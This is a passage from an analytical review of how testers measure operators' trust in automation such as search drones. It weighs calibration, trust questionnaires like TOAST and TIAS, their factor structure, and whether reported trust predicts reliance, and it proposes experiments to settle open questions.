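Testers can estimate a drone's accuracy by hiding dummies in known places or sending people to search some of the buildings again, but the estimate is often rough. If a drone is right in 16 of 20 buildings, its measured accuracy is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 92 percent. A gap of 15 points, like operator A's, could easily be due to error in the estimate.

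*Trust in automated vehicles* observes that researchers usually judge calibration instead of measuring it, and argues that judging it tells them more about how, why and when people use automation. For example, a driver who gets ready to take over just before the car is likely to request it seems well calibrated, even if nobody has calculated the gap between the driver's trust and the car's ability. Judging calibration is a sensible fallback when the numbers are unavailable. But observers who already know how things turned out may judge too harshly, as Hawley thought the Army board had done after the second Patriot shootdown.

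A machine's ability also varies with conditions. Testing a drone by day and night, with and without smoke, and in rubble and open ground makes eight combinations, or 160 buildings at 20 per combination. Few field tests could include that many for every operator. A tester can instead choose the few conditions in which the drone's ability is likely to differ most, and ask operators how much they trust it in each.

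Operators face the same problem, because they learn only from the conditions they meet. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a 2015 study in which 15 drivers made ten trips with a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. Their trust rose steeply after the first trip and levelled off after the fifth. Their understanding of the system came to exclude limitations that they had read about in the manual but never met on the road. The paper therefore recommends measuring experience by the range of situations a person has met instead of by hours or kilometres. An operator who has flown 200 hours, all in daylight, would still count as a beginner at night.

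A software update can change a machine overnight, while trust takes time to catch up. Lee and See report that in experiments from the early 1990s, trust fell and recovered gradually after faults. Trust may not recover at all if people have stopped using the machine, because they can't see that it has improved. Over-trust can also persist, because people check a trusted machine less often and so catch fewer of its mistakes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that many studies rely on one overall rating, although calibration changes as people learn. At a minimum, testers should record the software version and measure both trust and ability again after a major update.

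*CRiDiT* goes further by estimating both trust and trustworthiness while the system is running and warning the user when the gap between them grows too large. This could help when conditions change, if the estimate of trustworthiness is sound. If that estimate left out the effect of smoke, the warning would prompt a rightly cautious operator to trust the drone more.

### When transparency makes calibration worse

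Lee and See recommend correcting poor calibration by showing operators more of how the machine works, including intermediate results in a form they can understand. The 2026 experiment on used cars tested a version of this idea. One group saw the AI system's verdict, while the other also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. Half of each group also received written explanations.

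Mishra and colleagues expected that these extra details would help people to tell right advice from wrong. Instead, people accepted more of both:

| | Verdict only | Separate conclusions and explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |

The separate conclusions changed people's behaviour only when the conclusions agreed. When they conflicted, people did not become more careful. People apparently took agreement as proof that the system was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75 percent of the time whether its conclusions agreed or not.

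This is good evidence that people can mistake a detailed answer for a reliable one. It is weaker evidence against showing such details on a real machine, where agreement between two sensors often makes an answer more likely to be right. The extra acceptance also did some good because most of the advice was right, though the same display would have done harm with a system that was usually wrong.

Other kinds of transparency have mixed results. Raees and Papangelis found no clear benefit from explanations based on examples or on the features the system used, or from showing how uncertain the system was. Measures that made people think before accepting advice, or gave them a second opinion, did better. Most of the studies in their review used people without relevant expertise, so trained operators might benefit more from explanations. In Shaw's experiment, telling students how often each drone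 was right brought their trust closer to the drones' ability. A record of past performance may therefore be a better starting point than an account of the software's reasoning, especially if the record separates day and night results.

### Trust that is good enough for the task

A team may not need perfectly calibrated trust. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that trust only has to be sufficient for the task at hand. They call this "satisficing" trust, from a term for settling on something good enough. The level required can change during a mission even if the robot doesn't. A team needs little trust in a slow rover to let it map an empty building alone, but should require much more once a drone flies near civilians.

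If operators trust a robot less than a task requires, the team can try to raise their trust, for example by having the robot explain a mistake. The team can also lower the level of trust required by giving a person more control. An operator who doesn't trust a drone to fly past a crowd can steer it by hand for two minutes and then let it continue. When operators trust a robot with a task that is beyond it, Webb and Hunt suggest timely warnings about its limitations.

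Their proposal is practical because a team can often take control faster than it can change anyone's mind. But it is still an outline, without a method for setting the required level. A minimum level of trust also doesn't protect against over-trust. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have met almost any minimum. To know when to reduce trust, the team still needs some idea of what the machine can do.

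The costs in the delegation example suggest one way to set the level. An operator who has only the drone's alert to go on should send a team if:

chance that the alert is right > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm counts as 5 and a miss as 100, sending the team is justified when an alert has at least a 5 / 105, or about 5 percent, chance of being right. About 35 percent of that drone's alerts are right, because people are in so few of the buildings. An operator who believes that only 15 percent are right under-trusts the alerts by 20 points but still correctly sends the team. If a false alarm were as bad as a miss, the required chance would be 50 percent, and nobody should go in on an alert alone. An operator who thought that 60 percent of the alerts were right would then mistakenly send a team into danger, while one who thought 45 percent were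 right would correctly hold back. Testers with little time should therefore measure calibration most carefully where a plausible error in trust would change what the operator does.

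## Do the dimensions measure different things?

Separate scores for competence, understanding and integrity are useful only if the same operator's scores on the three can differ. If everyone who thinks a drone is competent also claims to understand it and expects it to follow the rules, a tester learns no more from asking about all three than from asking about one. Researchers have mostly studied this with factor analysis and nearly always find more than one factor, but this is weaker evidence for separate dimensions than it seems.

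### Factors in TOAST and the Chancey scale

When Wojton, Porter and colleagues published TOAST in 2020, they tested it on two independent samples, one military-affiliated and one civilian. In both samples, the answers formed the same two factors, understanding and performance. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, reports that the TOAST study had 331 participants.

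The same two factors appeared in both samples, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But both samples answered the same nine statements, so an effect of the wording would also appear in both. All four statements about understanding begin with "I understand", and none of the five about performance does. Razin and Feigh warn that similarly worded statements tend to cluster together. A tester could check for this by rewording some of the statements about understanding, for example as "I can predict what the drone will do next", and seeing whether the same two factors still appear.

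The Chancey scale, which scores performance, process and purpose, comes from a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor that has a weaker record. According to Razin and Feigh, Madsen and Gregor tested its 25 statements on only 75 people in 2000, and the factors they found didn't match the five they had proposed. A retest in 2017 found four factors.

There is better evidence that the three parts Chancey kept (performance, process and purpose) measure different things. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, combined ratings from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments with the same imperfect warning system. The students had rated it more than once, so the researchers separated differences between people from changes in each person's ratings. The three parts formed separate factors, as Lee and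 See's theory predicts.

These students had also completed the TIAS, and the two questionnaires were only weakly related. The TIAS's trust items predicted all three Chancey scores, with small to medium effects, but its distrust items predicted none. Two experiments that both report "trust" may therefore have measured largely different things. The weak relationship is surprising because Razin and Feigh note that the TIAS usually correlates well with questionnaires about a machine's capability. The distrust items probably explain most of the discrepancy.

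### Trust and distrust in the TIAS

Factor analyses of the TIAS have repeatedly separated trust from distrust, which Jian and colleagues had earlier treated as opposites. Spain and colleagues found this split in 2008 among 60 students who monitored a display with an automated aid, and *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the trust between People and Automation Scale* reports it in samples of 310 and 508 Chinese adults.

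The Army Research Laboratory has checked the split with its own data. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) pooled 503 usable questionnaires from 91 people across six experiments in which people and a software agent looked for targets in a simulated environment. They analysed all 503, then only the first from each person, so that people who had answered many times wouldn't dominate. Both analyses produced a trust factor and a distrust factor. With the distrust ratings reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56 in the full set and 0.69 in the smaller one.

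Those correlations are consistent with two dimensions, but the answers mostly varied along one. In the full set, the strongest dimension accounted for 60 percent of the variation and the next for 16 percent. Wright and colleagues describe the two-factor model as a good fit, although their own test showed significant misfit in both sets.

Scharowski and colleagues have the largest sample. Each of their 1,485 participants in the United States watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the machine did well, and in the other it did badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers then compared how well one factor and two factors reproduced the TIAS answers:

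| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFI (improvement over assuming no correlations) | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR (typical error in the predicted correlations) | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA (misfit, allowing for the model's complexity) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

Two factors clearly fit better than one, but they fail the third test. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found when people rated single words.

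Scharowski and colleagues argue that a single score doesn't distinguish new users, who may have no reason to trust or distrust a machine, from experienced users, who may have good reasons for both. If a new drone operator rates all twelve TIAS statements 2 and an experienced one rates them all 6, their average scores after reversing the distrust items are 3.7 and 4.3. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, even though the new operator knows almost nothing about the drone and the experienced one may trust it by day and distrust it in smoke.

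This is a good reason to look at the two averages. But the tester would learn more by asking the experienced operator about day and smoke separately, and could identify the new operator from the flight log. An operator who rates every statement 6 may also not be reading them. Wright and colleagues discarded questionnaires in which most of the trust and distrust ratings were the same number, because they considered such answers contradictory. This removes careless people, but also anyone who both trusts and distrusts the machine, and those people would be the best evidence that trust and distrust are separate.

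### How wording can create a distrust factor

Negative statements often group together in factor analysis even when they concern the same thing as the positive ones. This happens partly because some people tend to agree with any statement, which raises their scores on the trust items but lowers their scores on the reverse-scored distrust items.

A small tendency of this kind is enough. Suppose that there is only one attitude, which accounts for 60 percent of the variation in every rating. A habit of agreeing, unrelated to the attitude, accounts for another 10 percent, and chance for the remaining 30. The correlations are then:

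- between two trust items, or two reversed distrust items: 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7
- between a trust item and a reversed distrust item: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

A factor analysis would find two factors with a correlation of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Wright and colleagues found a similar result in people's first answers, though nobody in this example has a separate feeling of distrust.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording could explain their two factors, but think that theory justifies the distinction anyway. They also point to emotions, which they measured after each video. Scharowski and colleagues expected pleasant feelings to go mainly with trust and unpleasant ones mainly with distrust:

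| | Trust score | Distrust score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant feelings | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Unpleasant feelings | −0.32 | 0.46 |

The two correlations in each row differ in size, which suggests that distrust isn't simply the reverse of trust. But a habit of giving high ratings would also produce this pattern. It would strengthen the positive correlations and weaken the negative ones, because the emotion questionnaire also consists of separate pleasant and unpleasant words.

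The TIAS's negative statements are also its statements about deception and harm, which Razin and Feigh classify mainly under integrity and goodwill. Its "distrust" factor could therefore reflect negative wording, a separate feeling of distrust, or doubts about the machine's honesty. The weak link with the Chancey scale doesn't show which explanation is right, because that scale doesn't cover deception or harm.

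Researchers could test these explanations by writing both positive and negative statements about each subject. For a search drone, they might pair "It finds the people who are there" with "It misses people", and "It stays out of no-fly zones" with "It flies where it shouldn't". If the answers group by subject, operators probably see competence and integrity as different things. If they group by whether the statements are positive or negative, the distrust factor is probably an artefact of the wording.

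### Razin and Feigh's model

Razin and Feigh compared many questionnaires to answer this question. They searched earlier reviews and the studies these cited, and found 173 experiments published by June 2021 that had asked people about their trust in a machine. The experiments used 62 different questionnaires, and a third of the experiments used one that the experimenters had developed themselves.

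Razin and Feigh then took 25 questionnaires that had several factors and acceptable evidence of reliability and validity. Different researchers had often given similar factors different names, so Razin and Feigh compared the statements and sorted the factors into ten groups:

| Stage | Factor | Questionnaires with it, out of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before meeting the machine | Faith in technology | 10 |
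| First impressions | Familiarity | 6 |
| | Resemblance to known systems | 6 |
| | Emotional response | 11 |
| Between first impressions and trust | Shared mental model | 12 |
| Trust learned from use | Capability-based trust | 19 |
| | Affective trust (the machine supports my goals) | 15 |
| | Structural trust (it follows rules and norms) | 9 |
| | General trust | 14 |
| Decision | Intention to use | 12 |

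They combined estimates from 15 studies to model how the factors are connected. In this model, people's general views of technology and first impressions shape their mental model of the machine. The mental model supports the three specific kinds of trust, which contribute to general trust, and general trust influences whether people intend to use the machine. Razin and Alexander's three types of trust for military testers match these three specific kinds.

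The links to general trust are the most relevant to this dispute. Razin and Feigh report partial correlations, which hold other measured factors constant, of 0.47 for capability-based trust, 0.40 for structural trust and 0.37 for affective trust, from between five and eight studies each. This suggests that integrity and goodwill, as well as competence, matter to people's overall trust. The five results for structural trust agree closely, while those for the other two vary widely. But not every study measured all three kinds. If a study left out competence, its figure for integrity may include some of the effect of competence.

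Most of the model's 29 links rest on only one study (15 links) or two (five links). The other nine rest on three or more, but in seven of those the results differ a great deal. The link from structural trust to intended use (0.12) and the link between affective and structural trust (0.43) each come from a single study. For three links, one study found that the influence ran in the opposite direction from the others. Razin and Feigh caution that statistical models of this kind don't prove causation.

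Razin and Feigh also used judgment in their sorting. Their "shared mental model" group includes both TOAST's understanding score and ease of use from a questionnaire about online shops, but someone can find a shop easy to use without knowing how it works. Some of the agreement among questionnaires may therefore come from their broad categories.

They argue that the kinds of trust must differ because different things affect them. In one of their own experiments, familiarity affected capability-based trust but not structural trust. In their combined figures, however, the link from familiarity is about the same for capability-based trust (0.23, from two studies) and structural trust (0.21, from one study).

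### One general attitude behind the answers

Even when the factors are real, people's answers may mostly reflect a general attitude. An operator who likes a drone may rate it highly on everything, including things they have never seen it do. Researchers can test for this with a bifactor model, in which each answer depends partly on a general factor that all the statements share and partly on a narrower one.

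The best evidence comes from research on trust in people and institutions. For *A general factor for trust*, Mancini, Moroney and Howieson (2025) surveyed 588 adults in Australia and New Zealand about their local police and about someone they knew well. Models with many separate factors fitted best, which would usually suggest that trust has many dimensions. But when the researchers added a general factor, every survey statement was significantly related to it. The evidence for a general factor was stronger for the familiar person than for the police.

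Two other studies found something similar. In 2022, *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More* examined ratings of supervisors' ability, benevolence and integrity. It recommended treating the scale as "essentially unidimensional", although the narrower factors explained some additional variation. *Trust in close relationships revisited*, a 2025 study, found a strong general factor behind 847 people's ratings of predictability, dependability and faith. Muir based the first scale of trust in machines on these same three ideas, which are close to what the Chancey scale measures.

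A strong general factor doesn't make separate scores worthless. Suppose that a general attitude accounts for 64 percent of the variation in each statement about a drone, a specific opinion on competence or understanding for 9 percent, and chance for 27 percent. With four statements per score, the general attitude cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The share of the remaining variation that reflects real differences of opinion is:

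0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27 / 4) = 0.57

The other 43 percent is chance. A tester shouldn't conclude much from one operator scoring the drone a point higher for competence than for understanding. The average difference among 40 operators is much more dependable, because most of the chance variation cancels out. The tester could reasonably use that average to decide between fixing the drone and improving the training.

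Correlations between the ratings also depend on which machines people have seen. If one drone in a test is accurate, easy to follow and well behaved, and the other is none of these, the three ratings will rise and fall together even if operators can tell the qualities apart. Factor analysis can't distinguish this from a general attitude toward each drone, so researchers have to change one quality at a time.

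### Do different changes move different scores?

If two scores measure different things, some change to the machine should affect one score more than the other. Trust and distrust have mostly failed this test. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, replacing the bad chatbot with the good one raised trust by 2.57 points and lowered distrust by 2.50. For the cars, trust rose by 2.04 and distrust fell by 2.05. A tester who already had the trust score would have learned almost nothing more about these changes from the distrust score.

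Wright and colleagues believe that they found a difference. They reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people identified threats with an agent that shared its reasoning to different degrees:

| What the agent did | Average trust | Average distrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no reasons | 4.67 | 2.42 |
| Gave its reasons | 4.97 | 2.23 |
| Also showed what it had inferred from the person's input | 5.16 | 2.14 |
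| Gave its reasons, but the person had to fill in missing ones | 4.50 | 2.55 |

The effect of the agent's behaviour differed significantly between the trust and distrust scores, which the researchers take as evidence for separating them. But they hadn't reversed the distrust ratings for this comparison. Without that reversal, one score rises when the other falls, so a single dimension would also produce a difference. The four pairs of averages have an almost perfect negative correlation of −0.996.

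Their other evidence is that people who thought the agent made more mistakes reported less trust in all four conditions, but significantly more distrust in only one. This fits the idea that distrust concerns something other than reliability. With 20 people, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so two similar correlations, such as 0.40 and 0.45, could be classified differently.

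There is a little more evidence that the Chancey scale's dimensions measure different things. In a 2018 experiment that Yamani and colleagues included in their analysis, students steered a simulated aircraft while using a warning system that was right 70 percent of the time. When the steering was harder, they rated the system lower for performance and process but not for purpose. This makes sense, because busier students would see less of what the system does and how, but would have no reason to change their minds about why it exists. Chancey's alarm experiment and the research on eye movements also linked different behaviour to different scores, though both had little data for such fine distinctions.

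The four experiments also allow a comparison of how sensitive the two questionnaires are:

| What the experimenters changed | TIAS | Chancey scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder steering (2018) | Trust fell | Trust fell |
| Priority for steering over other tasks (2023) | No clear effect | Harder steering no longer lowered the performance score |
| Harder steering, with interruptions (2024) | No clear effect | Trust fell |
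| A third task at the same time (unpublished in 2024) | Trust rose | No clear effect |

Neither questionnaire is consistently more sensitive. More importantly, the experimenters changed the students' other work, not the warning system. A score that falls when the operator is busier may reflect a real loss of confidence, or it may reflect strain. Finding out which questionnaire better detects a change in the machine would require an experiment that varies the machine itself.

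*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) starts from the premise that questionnaires written for trust in people or in ordinary automation may miss what is particular to teams of people and autonomous agents. That concern is reasonable, since none of the four experiments above involved a machine that acted as a teammate. Testers should read the corrigendum to the study, published in the same volume of proceedings, before using the study's results to choose a questionnaire.

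### An experiment that would settle the dispute

A better experiment would independently vary a search drone's competence, its integrity and the operators' understanding of it. Half the operators would get a drone that finds 95 percent of people, and half would get one that finds 70 percent. Half of each group would learn why the drone flies where it does, while the rest would have an equally long lesson on something irrelevant. In each of the resulting four groups, half the drones would stay out of a no-fly zone and half would cut through it, without finding more people or saving any time. Each operator would experience only one of the eight combinations.

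All the operators would then rate the drone's competence, their own understanding and the drone's integrity, using equal numbers of positive and negative statements. If these are separate dimensions, each change should mainly affect the score for its own dimension. If operators have only one attitude, a drone that enters the no-fly zone should lose about as much on competence as on integrity. Some spillover would fit both views, because an operator who sees a drone break one rule may reasonably wonder what else is wrong with it. The researchers should therefore compare the sizes of the effects, not just check which are significant.

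If a change moves the score it targets by half a point more than another score, researchers would need about 150 operators to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and a correlation of 0.6. The Army's six experiments had 94 participants in total, so a simulator would suit this study better than a single field test.

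The researchers should also record what the operators do. They could count how many alerts each operator checks, ask operators to predict the drone's next move, and measure how closely operators monitor the drone near the no-fly zone. If the integrity score predicted this monitoring better than the competence score did, it would be worth collecting even if the two scores were highly correlated. If it didn't, and both scores moved together whatever the researchers changed, testers could drop one of them.

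## Does reported trust predict what operators do?

In most experiments, reported trust only weakly predicts how much people rely on a machine, at least when researchers compare one person with another. This matters because testers often collect trust scores to learn whether operators will use a machine once the test is over. A questionnaire takes five minutes, while it may take months to find out whether a unit flies its new drone. But the scores can replace that observation only if people who report more trust also rely on the machine more.

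### Comparing people and comparing machines

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both reported trust and the use of automation, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In an earlier version of the review, reported in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), the correlation averaged 0.15 across 14 articles, so trust accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in use. With a correlation that low, roughly 55 percent of the more trusting half of a group would also be in the half that used the automation more, compared with 50 percent if trust and use were unrelated.

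The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes come from small samples. The 0.71 comes from six people, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.97. The average also depends heavily on a single 2020 study, which supplied five of the 25 correlations and about half of the people counted. Without that study, the average, weighted by sample size, would be about 0.10. Patton also notes that one article reported the value of a significant correlation but not that of a non-significant one, which may have distorted the average slightly.

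In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised both trust and use, but it raised trust about twice as much. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) later reported two experiments, in which 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of snow, using forecasts that were either 70 or 90 percent reliable. Here too, people trusted the more reliable forecasts more and followed them more.

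The results for people and for machines are compatible. Suppose a software update makes a search drone more reliable, and operators' average trust rises from 4 to 5 while the share of buildings they leave to the drone rises from 60 to 70 percent. Both averages can rise even if the operators who trust each version most are no more likely than the others to use it. In that case, a tester could use trust scores to guess which version operators will use more, but not which operators are more likely to use either version.

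Even when comparing versions of a machine, whether higher trust predicts more use depends on why trust rose. In these experiments the machine improved, and people could have responded directly to the improvement. If a builder raises trust by giving a drone a friendlier voice, operators may not use it more.

### The TOAST experiment of 2022

Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST, the questionnaire with separate scores for understanding and performance, predicts real choices. They analysed data from 294 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants sorted pictures of bullet cartridges, sending full ones to soldiers and empty casings to a warehouse. They could leave the sorting to a program called Helper, which was right 90 percent of the time for half of them and 60 percent for the rest. Half of each group read an explanation of how Helper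 worked, and the others read a text of similar length that didn't explain it.

In the first part, participants saw a closed box and a message about where Helper would send it. They could accept this by doing nothing, or press the space bar, wait a second, see the object and sort it themselves. They had five minutes for up to 60 boxes. In the second part, they had to decide in advance whether they or Helper would sort each block of four boxes. Each mistake now carried a penalty of 1 to 100 points, depending on the block.

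Participants answered TOAST before training and after each part:

| Average TOAST score | Before training | After single boxes | After blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helper right 90 percent of the time | 5.52 | 5.57 | 5.27 |
| Helper right 60 percent of the time | 5.59 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

After the single boxes, trust fell significantly among people with the poor Helper but not among those with the good one. Most of the fall was in the performance score, which dropped by 0.58 points, compared with 0.16 for understanding. In the second part, trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. Porter and Fealing suggest that people may trust a machine less when they can't overrule it on each decision. But the penalties began at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop.

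The final TOAST scores had almost no correlation with behaviour (r = −0.03). With 294 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result. The choice of behaviour might. Porter and Fealing didn't correlate TOAST with how often each person used Helper. They used the slope b in this equation, which describes how strongly a person reacted to the penalty:

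share of blocks sorted by hand = a + b × ln(penalty)

Someone who trusted Helper completely and used it for every block would have a slope of zero, as would someone who distrusted it completely and sorted every block by hand. TOAST scores could therefore have predicted the overall rate of use very well without correlating with the slope.

The slopes were also small and hard to measure. The share of people who sorted by hand ranged only from 56 percent, at the lowest penalty, to 69 percent, and each person made at most 15 choices. The pay may be one reason. Participants earned $1, plus 50 cents if they kept their total penalty in the second part to 10 points with the good Helper or 20 with the poor one. A single mistake in a block with a penalty of 24, 50 or 100 lost them the bonus, and further mistakes did not affect their pay. Only 36 of the 294 participants earned the bonus.

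Another 120 of the 419 people who started the experiment quit, and 63 percent of those who quit had been assigned to read the explanation. The people who finished that condition were probably more patient than average, so comparisons between the explained and unexplained groups are unreliable.

One finding does suggest a link between trust and use. People with the poor Helper trusted it less and sorted by hand more often than people with the good one. Patton and Wickens found the same pattern when researchers changed a machine's reliability.

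### Army aviators at a simulator

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a technical report (2026-01) of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Working on a computer, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored a system and handled communications, all at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt offered it when their performance fell too low. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70 percent reliable and two with automation that was 90 percent reliable.

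Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general readiness to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the TIAS. The software recorded whether they switched on automation without a prompt, whether they accepted prompts, and how long they left the automation on.

Neither questionnaire significantly predicted any of the three behaviours. The type of task made a large difference to unprompted use:

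| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on automation unprompted, out of 68 |
| --- | --- |
| Resource management | 59 |
| Tracking | 51 |
| Communications | 25 |
| System monitoring | 24 |

Workload predicted whether operators accepted a prompt. Their average rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't. More time with the automation on was associated with better task scores, although it didn't make the work feel easier.

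Ranes and colleagues conclude that there was no relationship between reported trust and use, but 17 people are too few to show this. If the true correlation across people were 0.15, a study of this size would find it significant only about 9 percent of the time. Researchers would need about 350 people for an 80 percent chance of finding it. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. They may have considered 70 percent good enough, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, or five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference. The effects of task and workload are more convincing, because they were large enough to appear even in a small sample.

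### An experiment with a stronger link

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) found a stronger link between reported trust and behavior than some other recent studies. Students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of a program that recommended which way to turn. Each student faced 40 situations and then answered "Did you trust the automated system to give accurate advice?" on a ten-point scale. Among the 72 students in the first experiment, trust correlated with following the advice at 0.45. In the second experiment, with 56 students, the correlation was 0.59 for those who also saw how confident the program was in its advice and 0.67 for those who didn't.

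Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low, since trust explained less than half of the variation in behaviour. But they are three to four times the average in Patton's review (which already includes the first of them, from an earlier report of the same experiment). They may be higher because the trust question was about this program's advice, and the behaviour measured was following that advice.

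The students' stronger results may instead reflect how their trust was measured. They rated their trust after making all their decisions, and the same questionnaire also asked whether they had followed the advice. Someone who remembered following it most of the time might conclude that they must have trusted it. The TIAS and the final TOAST also came after the behaviour they were supposed to predict, so timing alone can't explain the difference. A tester who wants a forecast still needs to know whether trust measured beforehand predicts later use.

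### Why the link is often weak

#### Confidence in one's own ability

Operators choose between the machine and themselves, so their opinion of the machine is only half of what they need. For example, two operators might rate a drone and their own searching from 1 to 10:

| | Trust in the drone | Confidence in own searching | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator F | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Operator G | 4 | 2 | +2 |

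F trusts the drone more than G does, but F will probably search by hand and G will probably use the drone. A tester who looked only at trust would predict the reverse.

Patton tested this idea with 150 students in a simulated warehouse, who sent off trucks as soon as they were full while also matching barcodes on packages. Twice, the students could choose whether to turn on an 86 percent reliable alert that told them when a truck was full. Students who never turned it on trusted it less than the others, but those who used it once reported about as much trust as those who used it twice. Self-confidence differed among all three groups and was lowest in students who used the alert twice. The gap between trust and self-confidence also differed clearly among the groups.

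This is decent evidence that testers should ask about both. But Patton asked the questions after each choice, to avoid influencing it, so some students may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. The difference is also an imperfect predictor. In a 2019 experiment that Patton cites, people who trusted themselves more than the automation still used it some of the time.

#### Workload

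The aviators' response to prompts fits the idea that overloaded operators accept help even from a machine they distrust. A result from *When To Seek Help* (2024) also fits, but it is weaker evidence because participants reported their own reliance on a robot. A line fitted to their ratings of trust and reliance put reliance at about 3.3 on an 11-point scale when trust was zero.

If workload overrides trust, trust should predict use better when operators have time to choose. Short cites evidence for this from Ku and colleagues (2025). *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* seems to report the opposite, that the link between trust and use gets stronger as autonomous systems become more complex and situations less familiar. The two findings may concern different kinds of difficulty. Operators fall back on trust when a machine is too complex to judge easily by other means,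 while a heavy workload leaves them less choice.

Testers can't assume, however, that operators will rely on a machine more when their work gets harder. In the second ship experiment, students followed 81 percent of recommendations in easy situations but only 64 percent in hard ones. They apparently noticed that the program made no mistakes in the easy situations and was wrong 41 percent of the time in the hard ones. In Patton's warehouse experiment, making the barcodes harder to match had no clear effect on use. In a later experiment on detecting hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels.

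#### The cost of checking

An operator who wants to keep losses low should check an alert if:

chance that the alert is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong alert > cost of checking

Suppose acting on a wrong alert costs $100. One operator thinks 10 percent of a drone's alerts are wrong, and another thinks 30 percent are, so they expect to lose $10 and $30, respectively, on each alert they act on without checking. Both should check if checking costs $5, and neither should if it costs $50. Their difference in trust leads them to behave differently only if checking costs between $10 and $30.

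This could explain many weak results from laboratories, where checking often takes a second or two. It also means that a tester can't assume a correlation found on a quiet test range will hold in battle, because the burden of checking will be different.

The behaviour that reveals trust can also vary with the situation. *How Can I Trust You?*, a 2025 driving study, notes that people who trust a self-driving car may leave it switched on and also watch the road less. A driver who keeps the system on but never looks away from the road would appear to trust it by the first measure but not the second. In Patton's earlier review, trust had an average correlation of −0.31 with how much people watched the automation, stronger than its correlation with use. But that average comes from only three correlations in two small studies.

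#### Too little variation

If all the operators in a test trust a drone about equally, their trust can't explain why some use it more. A correlation of 0.5 in a varied group would fall to about 0.28 in a group whose trust scores were half as spread out. This is a risk in a test with ten similar soldiers, but it doesn't account for the two null results above, because trust scores varied in both studies. Their standard deviation was about one point on the seven-point scale in the TOAST experiment and about 0.9 among the aviators.

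A more likely problem is that the studies recorded too little behaviour. Patton's students made two choices each, and participants in the TOAST experiment completed about 12 blocks on average. A few yes-or-no choices measure a person's habits only roughly, which weakens any correlation with reported trust. Recording 50 decisions per operator would help more than adding items to the questionnaire.

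#### Questions that are too general

The aviators gave one TIAS rating per trial for automation that covered four tasks. An aviator who trusted it to track a target but not to handle the radio would have had no way to report this. The aviators' behaviour varied most between tasks within a trial, and a single rating per trial can't explain those differences.

To predict whether operators will check a drone's alerts in smoke, a tester should therefore ask how much they trust its alerts in smoke. The ship experiments support this advice but don't prove it, because they differed from the aviation study in many other ways.

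### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, so researchers need an experiment that varies their causes separately. Operators could supervise simulated search drones in a series of short missions. They would fill in TOAST at the start. Before each mission, they would estimate how often the drone's alerts will be right and how often they themselves would be right without the drone.

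Each operator would supervise either two drones or six, and checking an alert would take 2, 15 or 60 seconds. Each operator would try all six combinations in random order. Half the operators would work with drones of very different quality, from 60 to 95 percent accurate, and the rest with drones that were all between 75 and 80 percent accurate. The software would record which alerts operators accepted without checking. Each explanation leads to a different prediction:

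| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Self-confidence | The gap between the two estimates predicts use better than trust in the drone does |
| Workload | Trust predicts use with two drones but much less with six |
| Cost of checking | Trust predicts use best when checking takes 15 seconds |
| Too little variation | The correlation is higher among operators whose drones differ widely, but each extra point of trust adds about the same amount of use in both groups |
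| General questions | The estimate for the coming mission predicts use, and TOAST adds little |

Answering questions before every mission might itself make operators more cautious. The researchers could check this by having some operators answer only at the end and comparing how often the two groups accept alerts without checking them. They should also deduct a little pay for every mistake, without capping the total.

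## Does trust improve team performance?

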